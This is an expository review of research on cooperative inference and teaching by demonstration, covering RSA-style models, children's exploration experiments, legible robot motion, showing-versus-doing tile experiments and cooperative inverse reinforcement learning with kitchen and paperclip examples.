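*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) uses a table of which data fit which hypotheses. With even priors and β = 1, the back-and-forth amounts to rescaling the table's rows and columns in turn. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) proved that this process always converges if the table has no negative numbers and no row or column of all zeros. The starting table determines the limit.

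The starting point matters because the equations can have several solutions. If two examples fit two hypotheses equally well, teacher and learner could use the first example for hypothesis A and the second for B, or the reverse, or treat both examples as uninformative. Each arrangement satisfies both equations. Shafto and colleagues select one solution by starting from the choices of someone who picks examples at random.

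The value of β determines whether more rounds help. Suppose one example favours A over B at odds of 4 to 1 for a literal learner, and another favours B over A at the same odds. Each full round raises the odds to the power β. At β = 2 they go to 16 to 1 and then 256 to 1, at β = 1 they stay the same, and at β = 0.5 they fall to 2 to 1, then 1.4 to 1, and eventually to even odds. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) proved in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* that β = 1 is the dividing line more generally, when priors are even, costs are zero and there are as many messages as meanings. At any β, each round improves a combined score, which is β times the expected utility plus the randomness of the speaker's choices, but communication can get worse. Where some messages would be false, as with the toy, a β below 1 preserves some information but prevents certainty. At β = 0.5 the learner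 who sees only the squeak never becomes more than 75% certain.

Real teachers and learners also start from slightly different assumptions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that small differences in the table or the priors cause only small differences in the solution. Their version of the model applies the power only once, before the rescaling begins. But with a very high power, each party settles on the single best matching of examples to hypotheses, and a slight disagreement can leave them with completely different matchings.

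People probably don't reason through many rounds. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the RSA model with people's choices in an earlier reference game and found that it fit best after a single round, with β at 0.9. Shafto and colleagues use the fixed point to describe where good reasoning ends up, which people may reach by some shortcut.

### Rectangles, lines and causes

Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments, all with β fixed at 1. The first used a simple rule that classed each point on a board as inside or outside a hidden rectangle. Of 73 students, 18 first acted as teachers and chose points to show a learner where the rectangle was. The model predicts that teachers will place two inside points at opposite corners and outside points just beyond the edge. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points were in corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest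 the rectangle.

The same 18 students then acted as learners, as did 26 others who had not taught. When they saw two inside points that a teacher had supposedly chosen, both groups tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. The remaining 29 students, who had no teacher and picked their own points to ask about, did not. This comparison is imperfect because the groups differed in the points they saw as well as in what they believed about them.

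The second experiment avoids that problem. The concept was a category of lines clustered around a typical length, with no sharp boundary. Shafto and colleagues gave 27 such lines to each of 28 people and asked them to pick three to teach someone about the lengths. Random sampling would mostly produce three medium lines, but nearly half of the teachers chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts. Another 84 people then saw three lines and rated whether new ones belonged to the category. Some saw a teacher's choices and others saw random draws. In both groups, the researchers told some people that a teacher had picked the lines and others that the lines were random.

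People accepted a narrower range of new lines when they believed a teacher had chosen the examples. Those who saw random lines and wrongly believed a teacher had picked them accepted the narrowest range. Random lines tend to lie close together, and these learners apparently took these lines to mark the limits of the category.

In the third experiment, 86 students worked with three variables that could switch one another on. Two variables might each switch on the third, one might switch on both of the others, or the three might form a chain. Thirty of the students taught these structures by choosing two variables to switch on, and their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97.

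Learners then saw pairs of such actions and rated 12 possible structures. Suppose someone switches on the same variable twice, and both of the others come on each time. A single cause with two effects would produce this result, but so would a chain. But a teacher demonstrating a chain would have switched on the middle variable the second time, to show that only the last one follows. Learners who believed they had a teacher favoured the single cause more than the control group did, although the difference just missed statistical significance for those who had not taught first.

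The model also predicts what students will infer when a cause unexpectedly fails or an effect appears by chance. Only students who had first acted as teachers matched these predictions. Those who had taught first also matched the predictions more fully in the rectangle game. Shafto and colleagues suggest that these students remember which examples they would have used, so they don't have to work them out. As in the reference games, people were better at choosing informative signals than at interpreting them.

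More recently, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to teach three short bead patterns by making one necklace of ten beads in two colours. For the patterns 000, 11 and 001, the necklace 0000000111 also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns, while 0001100011 fits 46. The teaching model favours the first necklace, and it matched people's choices better than random sampling. Another 295 people learned more from the model's necklaces than from random ones, but learned most from necklaces made by people. The model improved when Ham and colleagues added a preference for laying out the patterns from left to right, which suggests that human teachers make assumptions about learners that the basic model leaves out.

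A machine can use the same model to learn from people. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) had 39 people teach rules such as "exactly five digits" by giving strings that did or didn't match. Many gave near misses, such as 12345 followed by 1234. A program that assumed a helpful teacher generally gave the correct rule a higher probability than one that assumed random strings, in one case 0.8 against 0.25. But it had only three candidate rules each time, and it did no better than the other program at β = 1, perhaps because people choose examples more selectively than that setting assumes. The teachers also mislabelled 6.6% of their strings, and Ouyang and Frank warn that such errors could especially harm a learner that assumes every example is helpful.

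### What a teacher leaves out

A learner can also draw conclusions from what a teacher doesn't do. *Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, gives the example of Tim, who pulls a knob on a complicated toy, hears it squeak, and stops. If Tim is showing an observer how the toy works, his stopping suggests that it has no other functions. The observer couldn't conclude this if Tim only wanted to hear a squeak, because he would then stop whether or not the toy did anything else.

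Watching someone pursue a goal can still reveal what the goal requires. In another of their examples, Bob presses two buttons at once and a light comes on. If the light needs both buttons, he had only one way to switch it on. If it needs only one, he could have pressed that button alone or both together, and would have pressed both only half the time. An observer who began by giving "left", "right" and "both" a probability of 1/3 each should now give "both" 1/2. IRL makes this kind of inference, which concerns the light Bob wanted, not whatever else the box can do.

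Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested the inference from omission on 85 children aged four to six in a science museum. The study's toy squeaked, lit up, played music and had a hidden mirror. An experimenter told 25 of the children "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak twice. She gave another 20 the same lesson but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. She pretended to 20 more that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. The last 20 saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to play and find out how the toy worked.

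| Condition | Play time | Different kinds of action | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 s | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Lesson interrupted | 180 s | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental squeak | 133 s | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.2 | n/a | 1.15 |

The taught children differed significantly from the other groups combined on every measure. They tried fewer kinds of action even in the first minute, so their shorter play time doesn't explain the result. The interrupted lesson is the most telling comparison, because those children had heard the same words and seen the same demonstration but had reason to think the teacher might have gone on to show more.

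In a second experiment with 64 children, those the experimenter taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions out of three, and those who overheard her teaching another child found a similar 0.75. Children who overheard her teaching their parent found 1.31, and those who saw her squeak the toy for her own enjoyment found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues reason that a lesson for another child suits a listener who knows about as much as that child, while a lesson for an adult may leave out different things. They can't rule out that children paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, although both groups that overheard a lesson learned about the squeak equally well.

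Instruction alone doesn't seem to have this effect. In a later experiment with preschoolers and a four-function toy, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* found that instruction reduced the variety of children's actions only when it was paired with a demonstration of the target function. This fits the explanation based on omission, since a teacher who demonstrates nothing hasn't chosen one function and left out the others.

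### When the inference is sound

The children taught in the museum reasoned well but reached a false conclusion, because the experimenter knew about the other three functions and deliberately kept quiet about them.

To see how much depends on the teacher, return to the toy that squeaks and may also light up. Let s be the chance that she would show only the squeak even if the toy did both. With even priors, a learner who sees only the squeak should believe that there is nothing else with probability

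1 / (1 + s)

A teacher who knows the toy and shows everything has s = 0, so the learner can be certain there is no light. If she doesn't know about the light, or only wanted a squeak, s = 1 and the learner should stay at 1/2. If she knows about the light but skips it half the time, s = 1/2 and he should be only 2/3 sure there isn't one. The learner's prior matters as well. If he was 80% sure at the start that the toy did both, then after watching this last teacher he should still be 2/3 sure that it does.

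A learner that infers preferences has the same problem, and a person's preferences are harder to show in full than a toy's functions. Suppose there are ten things that someone might care about, each with probability 1/2, and she demonstrates three. If she leaves out each thing she cares about with probability 1/2, independently of the others, then there is a 2/3 chance that she doesn't care about any given one of the seven she didn't show. The chance that she cares about none of the seven is only about 6%, but a robot that assumes she showed everything she cares about would be certain of it.

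The error affects what the robot does, because a preference missing from its reward function has a weight of zero. The robot would sacrifice what the person cares about for the smallest gain elsewhere. If she showed a household robot how to clear the table quickly but never how to handle her grandmother's china, it might infer that breakages don't matter to her.

She could prevent some of these errors by saying that she hasn't shown everything. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, a review of research on teaching, argues that teachers can use language to control how closely children stick to a lesson. Without such a warning, the learner will have trouble discovering the mistake. A robot that is certain the china doesn't matter has no reason to ask about it, just as the taught children had little reason to keep looking for the light.

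## Doing a task and showing a task

A parent showing a child how to tie shoelaces ties them more slowly than usual, with exaggerated movements and pauses at the important steps. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain what is special about demonstrations. Writing three even numbers on a blackboard serves only to teach, but a demonstration also gets a task done. The child has to work out which movements fasten the shoe and which are there to teach the child.

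### What actions mean by default

The RSA model starts from the conventional meanings of words, but actions have no such meanings. Ho and colleagues propose that an action's ordinary purpose takes the place of its literal meaning. People mostly act to get things done, so an observer who sees someone cross an orange tile can infer, as in IRL, that orange is probably safe. If the person crossing expects the observer to draw this inference, she can cross the tile to tell him that orange is safe.

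They give the example of a cyclist who takes her hands off the handlebars while a friend is watching. The movement has no conventional meaning. But her friend knows that people hold the handlebars to keep their balance, so she can use the movement to tell him that she doesn't need to. Sumers and colleagues, who compared demonstration with language as ways of teaching, describe demonstrations as non-symbolic communicative acts that rely on this kind of shared knowledge about people's goals and what physical objects allow them to do.

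As with words, an action's default meaning depends on the alternatives. If every route to the goal crossed an orange tile, crossing one would be no evidence that orange is safe, and she couldn't use it to teach that.

In what Ho and colleagues call instrumental planning, a person chooses actions for their effects on the world, such as reaching the goal without losing points. In belief-directed planning, she also considers how her actions will change an observer's beliefs. She may want the observer to learn the truth, but she could plan in the same way to hide her intentions. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue that psychologists have concentrated on how people predict each other's thoughts, for example that a friend who has been stuck in traffic will be angry. People also use this understanding to plan how to change those thoughts, such as by working out what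 would cheer the friend up.

### From doing to showing

The mathematics builds up from a person who is only doing the task. For a reward function R and a demonstration d, the model is:

Doing: P_do(d | R) = the product, over the steps of d, of exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′))

Observing: P_obs(R | d) ∝ P_do(d | R) · P(R)

Showing: P_show(d | R) ∝ P_obs(R | d)^α

Pragmatic observing: P_prag(R | d) ∝ P_show(d | R) · P(R)

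The first two lines are ordinary IRL with a literal observer. In the third line, which Ho and colleagues introduced in *Showing versus Doing*, the demonstrator prefers demonstrations that would lead this observer to the true reward function. The exponent α sets how reliably she picks the most informative one. It is separate from β because a person can be careless in doing the task but careful in teaching it, or the reverse. In the last line, a pragmatic observer infers the reward function by applying Bayes' rule to the behaviour of someone who is showing.

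The choice between crossing the orange tile and taking the detour is enough to follow the whole chain. With even odds that orange is safe, β = 1 and α = 2, the results are:

| | Chance she crosses if orange is safe | Chance she crosses if orange is dangerous | Observer's belief that orange is safe if she crosses | Observer's belief that orange is dangerous if she goes round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
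| Doing, with a literal observer | 50% | 12% | 81% | 64% |
| Showing, with a pragmatic observer | 83% | 8% | 91% | 85% |

The literal observer's belief that orange is safe is 0.81 if she crosses and 0.36 if she goes round. The 83% is the square of the first number divided by the sum of both squares: 0.81² / (0.81² + 0.36²) = 0.83.

Knowing that she is showing the task makes more difference to the observer when she goes round the orange tile than when she crosses it. Someone who is only doing the task goes round a safe tile half the time. Someone who is showing it would usually cross a safe tile to show that it is safe, so when she goes round, he can be fairly sure that orange is dangerous. Children made the same kind of inference when a teacher demonstrated only a toy's squeak, and his inference has the same weakness as theirs. If she was only trying to reach the goal, he should be 64% sure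 that orange is dangerous, rather than 85%.

### How much a lesson is worth

The formula for showing ranks demonstrations only by how informative they are. It does not count the points the demonstrator loses along the way, although a real demonstrator usually cares about them. It also requires a list of every walk she might take, so the researchers had to limit the length of the walks and exclude very unlikely ones.

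Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, therefore gave the demonstrator a combined reward at each step:

reward for showing = ordinary reward + κ · (rise in the observer's belief in the true reward function)

κ is the value to her, in points, of taking the observer from certainty that the truth is false to certainty that it is true. When κ = 0, she is only doing the task. To plan with this reward, she has to track both her position on the grid and what a literal observer would believe by now.

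In their later simulations of the tile task, Ho and colleagues set κ to 10. If the observer's belief that the orange tile is safe rises from 0.50 to 0.81 when the demonstrator crosses it, the crossing is worth 3.1 points to her. If she goes back and crosses again, his belief rises to 0.95, which is worth another 1.4 points. She would therefore accept a 2-point penalty for the first crossing but not for the second. When extra steps are free, however, she has a reason to keep going back and forth, which makes no sense to anyone who thinks she only wants to reach the goal.

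### When the robot does the signalling

Roboticists had already used similar mathematics with the roles reversed, to make a robot's movements easier for people to understand. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two qualities that researchers had tended to treat as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compared these qualities to two ways of writing by hand. People write their diaries in their usual hand, which is predictable, but make an effort to write legibly for other readers.

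They score the legibility of a path by the probability that an observer gives to the true goal G* along the way:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

This is an average over time, with weights f(t) that are larger near the start so that early clues count for more. For each possible goal, the observer works out how much longer (or worse by some other measure) the path would be than the best path to that goal. The goal's probability falls exponentially with this difference.

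Suppose a robot's hand reaches for one of two objects 10 units ahead of it, one 1 unit to the left of centre and the other 1 unit to the right. If it reaches straight for the right-hand object, then halfway there it is 5.02 units from that object and 5.22 from the other. The difference is only 0.2, so the observer gives the right-hand object a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%. If the hand swings out to 2 units right of centre at the halfway line, the distances are 5.10 and 5.83, and the probability rises to 68%, with a path only 4% longer than the straight one. If it swings out 5 units, the probability is 80%, but the path is 34% longer.

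By this calculation, more exaggeration always makes the goal clearer, but Dragan and Srinivasa doubted that this would hold for real observers. They showed 297 people online a moving point that exaggerated its path to different degrees. Moderate exaggeration helped people identify the goal, but beyond a certain level, more exaggeration did not help further. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident halfway through than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think that the point was heading for neither object. The model did not allow for this possibility, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far a legible path may depart from the expected one.

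In another of their studies, 432 participants watched videos of a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person. Viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, they averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Other viewers rated how well each path matched what they had expected. They rated the predictable path higher for the point and the person but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. A signaller who departs from the expected path has to know what the observer expects, and people don't agree on what to expect from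 an unfamiliar robot.

Researchers still use both measures. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same formula for legibility. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) repeats the warning that exaggerating a movement can make it more legible but less predictable.

In all of this work, the robot knows the goal and a person infers it, whereas a robot that learns preferences must infer what the person knows. Each kind of inference can help the other. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier studies found that people can give a robot more informative feedback when its movements are legible, but researchers know little about how legibility affects the kind of feedback they give.

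### What people do when they show

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments for *Showing versus Doing* to test whether people show in the way the formula predicts. In the first, 60 people moved around a grid with three marked squares, and all of them knew which one held a reward. Those in the doing group earned a bonus for reaching the reward. Those in the showing group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves, and the partner didn't know where it was.

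Suppose the reward is in the upper right and another marked square is in the lower right. A person who goes right and then up seems at first to be heading for the lower square, while going up first makes her goal clear sooner. For the two goals where the route could make such a difference, people in the showing group took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the doing group. The showing group did this even though their partner would see where they ended up anyway.

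For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups. People in the showing group swerved on the way there more often, on an average of 0.83 out of 3 trials, compared with 0.26 in the other group. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerve may have been meant to signal that the person was now heading directly for the goal. Whatever the reason, people were using a signal that the model didn't include, so a robot built on that model could not interpret it.

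The second experiment used the grid of coloured tiles, with all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours. After a practice phase, 58 people walked to the goal once for each combination. They knew which colours were safe, and they won or lost points according to the tiles they stepped on. The researchers told half of them that another person would watch their walks and then apply what he had learned to a different grid. That person's winnings would count towards the walker's bonus.

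People in the doing group took efficient routes. Those in the showing group went out of their way to step on several kinds of safe tile and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. They also looped, often across the boundary between two safe colours, and returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times per round on average, against 0.10 in the doing group. The two groups won about the same number of points. Extra steps carried no penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment how much people would sacrifice to teach.

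The walker has a reason to visit other safe tiles only because the observer faces a different grid and so needs to know about colours in general. If he just had to repeat the same task, she could do it efficiently and let him copy her.

In the 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues tested whether people in the showing group were simply wandering about more. They fitted an instrumental planner and a belief-directed planner to each person's walks, and let the instrumental planner's randomness vary so that it could account for aimless wandering. The belief-directed planner fitted the showing group's walks much better, but it was not significantly better for the doing group. The estimated value of κ averaged 5.31 in the showing group and 2.55 in the doing group.

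### Taking a risk to make a point

A demonstrator can also use her expectations to inform someone. In another experiment in the 2020 paper, 80 people crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a person over the next tile. They did this three-quarters of the time in rounds when they were strong and a quarter of the time in rounds when they were weak. Participants always knew whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The 41 people in the showing group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell this from their moves.

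She can teach her partner this by jumping many times and letting him count the successes, but a jump over a red tile conveys more, because she is unlikely to take the risk unless she expects to succeed. Suppose she would lose five points by walking round the red tile. The expected loss from jumping is 2.5 points if the jumpers are strong (a quarter of 10) and 7.5 points if they are weak. At β = 1, she jumps 92% of the time if they are strong and 8% of the time if they are weak. Now suppose they are strong, but she jumps and lands on the red tile. This failure is three times as likely with weak jumpers, so an observer who looked only at the outcome would give strong jumpers a probability of 25%. But her decision to jump favours strong jumpers by about 12 to 1, and an observer who takes both into account gives them a probability of 80%.

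People used this method. The showing group made 0.7 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Ho and colleagues also simulated a demonstrator who assumed that her observer could learn from outcomes but could not reason about her intentions. She jumped more than someone only doing the task, but she did not take more risky jumps. Real demonstrators therefore seem to expect observers to reason about their intentions, as the chain from doing to showing assumes. The groups differed less clearly than with the coloured tiles, because belief-directed planning also explained the doing group's behaviour somewhat better.

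### The teacher's contribution and the observer's

An observer may learn more from a person who is teaching because her actions contain better evidence, or because he knows that she is teaching and draws further conclusions. Ho and colleagues separated these two explanations in an experiment they first reported in 2018 and included again in the 2020 paper. The 58 people in the tile experiment had produced 464 walks, half of them by people who were showing. New participants each watched one walk and judged which colours were safe. Two people saw each walk with no information about the walker's intentions. Two others saw it after reading that their partner knew they were watching and "is trying to show you which colors are safe and dangerous". There were 1,856 observers in total, and the message was false for half of those who read it, because their walker had only been doing the task.

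The walker's intention and the message both affected how accurately the observer judged colours, but the intention had the larger effect. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the walker was showing, and 1.14 times as high when the observer had read the message. An observer who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right 78% of the time with a walker who was showing, and 73% of the time with the message.

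A second experiment repeated the design with the jumper tiles. For each of the 80 demonstrators, four people watched all 16 rounds and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and two of the four read that their partner was trying to show them. The results of the two experiments were:

| | Demonstrator was showing | Observer read that she was showing |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured tiles: odds of a correct judgement | 1.5 times as high | 1.14 times as high |
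| Coloured tiles: confidence, out of 100 | 3.3 points higher | 3.6 points higher |
| Jumper tiles: odds of a correct judgement | more than twice as high | no effect |
| Jumper tiles: confidence | no effect | no effect |

Ho and colleagues give two possible reasons why the message had no effect with the jumper tiles. Observers had to choose between two possibilities instead of eight, and the showing group's demonstrations were already so much more effective that they left little room for improvement. The result also isn't precise enough to rule out an effect as small as the one with the coloured tiles.

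The confidence figures suggest another reason why the message added so little accuracy. In the orange tile example, the observer's best guess is "safe" if she crosses and "dangerous" if she goes round, whether he is literal or pragmatic. These guesses are right 69% of the time if she is doing the task and 87% of the time if she is showing it. Realising that she is showing it makes him surer of each guess but doesn't change either one. Something similar may have happened with the coloured tiles, where the message raised confidence about as much as real teaching did but raised accuracy much less.

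The experiment may underestimate what observers gain by knowing that someone is teaching. Those who didn't get the message were told nothing, and some may have guessed from a walker's strange loops that she was trying to show them something. Bohn and Frank (2025) provide later evidence that people can reason this way in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*. In six experiments with 231 participants, adults drew pragmatic inferences from actions without any words, and did so more when the action was intentional. But in the studies by Ho and colleagues, simulated observers that followed the formulas exactly showed much the same pattern as the human ones, so the message's small effect can be explained without assuming a limit on human reasoning.

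The first gain requires a person who is willing to teach. The robot can be an entirely literal learner, because in the model she chooses her actions for an observer who thinks she is only doing the task. The second gain requires engineers to build a robot that assumes she is teaching, and that assumption has to be correct. In these experiments, the first gain was larger.

Ho and colleagues had already found the first gain with a machine in 2016. They gave the tile walks to Maximum-Likelihood IRL, an existing algorithm that looks for the reward function under which the observed behaviour is most likely. It doesn't account for teaching. Overall, it came closer to the true reward function when the walks came from people who were showing the task or from the simulated teacher. The researchers helped it by not letting it assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Without this restriction,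 a literal learner might take someone's loops on a safe tile as a sign that she earns points there. Milli and Dragan later tested literal and pragmatic robots on the same walks.

### People as teachers of machines

The demonstrators in all of these experiments believed that another person would watch them. Robots are harder to teach because people know less about how a robot learns and often have to control an unfamiliar machine while demonstrating.

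Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, asked people with no background in robotics to teach a robot arm to move to a target. In simulation, a program put the arm in various positions, and each of the 32 participants drew an arrow for the force that should act on it. The arm then learned a general rule from these examples. Half of the participants also saw the correct arrow after each demonstration, and their teaching error fell by about 69% over eight rounds of practice. The other half did not improve, although they could watch the arm perform what it had learned after each phase of the experiment. Across the study, trained teachers improved by nearly 80% on the skill they had practised and by about 64% on a new one. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, found similar gains of 89% and 70% when novices had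 to teach a skill with only eight demonstrations.

These gains are in a different ability from the one Ho and colleagues studied. Participants learned to demonstrate the right force, but they didn't have to choose the most informative situations. Zhu and colleagues had the program choose the positions partly because earlier research found that people struggle to pick situations that test whether a robot can generalise. This suggests that the skill people showed on a small grid of tiles, where they could easily see which examples would help, may not carry over to a robot arm.

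The way people control a robot also affects what they demonstrate. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared guiding a robot by hand, steering it with a joystick and directing it with gestures. No method was best for everything. The joystick worked very well for simple grasps from above, and gestures worked better than expected. A robot that interprets an odd movement therefore has to consider whether the controls caused it.

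Outside the laboratory, many demonstrations contain actions that are neither efficient nor meant to teach. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, set up a robot in a public space and collected 40 demonstrations from non-experts, who used it to add toppings to ice cream. People did the task in several ways, and not very efficiently. Some of the wasted movement came from mistakes with the controls, and some came from people trying things out.

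Yu and colleagues suggest asking demonstrators to report, as they work, what percentage of the task they have completed. In their studies, these reports helped identify actions that did no harm but made no progress, and demonstrators needed no extra time or effort to give them. A robot could use such reports to discount a failed attempt. Without them, a literal robot may treat the attempt as noise, while a robot that assumes every action is part of a lesson will try to infer why the person wanted it to see her fail.

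## The pragmatic robot in a cooperative game

In the tile experiments, telling observers that a walker was trying to teach them made their judgements only slightly more accurate. But those observers were judging a walk that had already ended, whereas a robot working alongside a person has to act on what it infers, and the person can respond to what it does. The case for a robot that reads actions as communication is strongest in this kind of joint work.

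A literal human only does the task, while a pedagogic human also demonstrates it to a literal robot. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic.

### A reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which many researchers now call an assistance game. Its two players are a human, who wants something denoted θ, such as a particular recipe, and a robot. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible θ. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that gives the highest total reward on average.

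Because the robot receives the same reward as the human, it gains by finding out what she wants. She gains too, because a better-informed robot will be more useful to her. Ho and colleagues had to set the value of teaching by hand, as κ, but in CIRL it follows from what the robot will do with the information. The robot also doesn't take on her desires. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for her but doesn't want any itself.

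Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about making office supplies to prove that teaching the robot can be worthwhile. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends.

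An expert who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she preferred, and one of each only if θ was exactly 0.5. A literal robot that expects this will make 90 staples after seeing two staples, 90 paperclips after two paperclips, and 50 of each after one of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples:

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
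|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. So even when a robot expects an isolated expert, acting like one isn't always the best way to teach it.

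Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the expected total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes her choice only when θ is near 0.5. The robot also doesn't need to be pragmatic, because a pragmatic robot that saw one of each would infer that θ was between 0.45 and 0.55, instead of exactly 0.5, but would still make 50 of each.

The robot was literal in the simulations as well. A simulated human steered it around a grid for the first half of the game, and then it had to earn reward on its own from a random starting point. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about anywhere else. A teaching human visited the other good areas too. In tests with 500 random reward functions, the robot performed better after the teaching demonstrations. It learned most from them when it assumed the human was moderately rational. If it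 expected perfect choices, many reward functions predicted the same route, so the human could not show it which one was hers.

These results explain why the human would teach. To justify a pragmatic robot, we also need a game in which the robot does better by expecting to be taught.

### Choosing for the pair

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single planner could find the best pair of policies if it controlled both players, but they acknowledged that nobody can program a real person to follow her half of the plan. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) replaced the perfectly rational human with a noisily rational one who chooses her actions by considering what the robot will infer from them.

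Let s be the state of the world, b the robot's belief about θ, and a_H and a_R the actions of the human and the robot. Q(s, b, a_H, a_R, θ) is the total reward the pair can expect if they take these actions now and she wants θ. Fisac and colleagues assume that she sees what the robot is starting to do before she commits herself. She then chooses by the softmax rule:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R, θ))

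In ordinary IRL, an action's value is the reward it would bring if the human were working alone or if the robot already knew what she wanted. In the cooperative game, the value also depends on how the robot will respond to the action. For example, adding spinach to a bowl is worth more if it stops the robot from puréeing the tomatoes for a soup she doesn't want.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with her softmax rule as the likelihood:

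b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) · b(θ)

It then takes the action with the highest expected value under its new belief. The remaining equation is a Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the reward now and the value of what follows:

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R, θ) = reward now + γ · expected value of Q(s′, b′, a′_H, a′_R, θ)

The marks indicate the next step, and γ is the discount factor.

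These equations depend on each other, as the teacher's and the learner's did, so the solution is again a fixed point. The value of adding spinach depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and what the robot should conclude depends on how valuable adding spinach would be for each recipe. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step, where there is no future help to influence, and find a fixed point at each step.

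The teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model wants the learner to believe the truth. Here, the human wants her dinner made and teaches the robot only as far as that helps. The robot is pragmatic rather than literal, so it expects her actions to be chosen partly to teach it, and she expects it to interpret them that way.

### Waiting instead of adding spinach

Fisac and colleagues illustrate the solution with a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human and the robot can both chop or slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, so the human can't make either dish alone. The pair earn a reward only if they make the dish she wants, and she can't or won't tell the robot which one.

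The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. On the second turn she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew what she wanted. She might then be waiting because she wants salad and is leaving the spinach to the robot, so it still believes she wants salad. A pragmatic robot assumes she knows it is unsure. It reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make that clear, so it infers that she wants soup, and they finish making it together.

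Suppose, for example, that the robot begins 75% sure that the person wants salad, and that someone who wants soup always waits. If someone who wants salad waits half the time, seeing the person wait raises the robot's probability of soup from 25% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%. If someone who wants salad waits only a tenth of the time, because she would normally add spinach as a signal, the probability rises to 77%.

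The human does the same things in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the robot's interpretation. This is the clearest form of the argument for a pragmatic robot. The weakness is that the robot draws its conclusion from something the human didn't do, and a real cook may stand still because she is looking for a knife.

### Success with four recipes

Fisac and colleagues also solved a version with four recipes, in which the robot began with no idea which one the human wanted. The pair made the right dish this often:

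| Rationality of the simulated human | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

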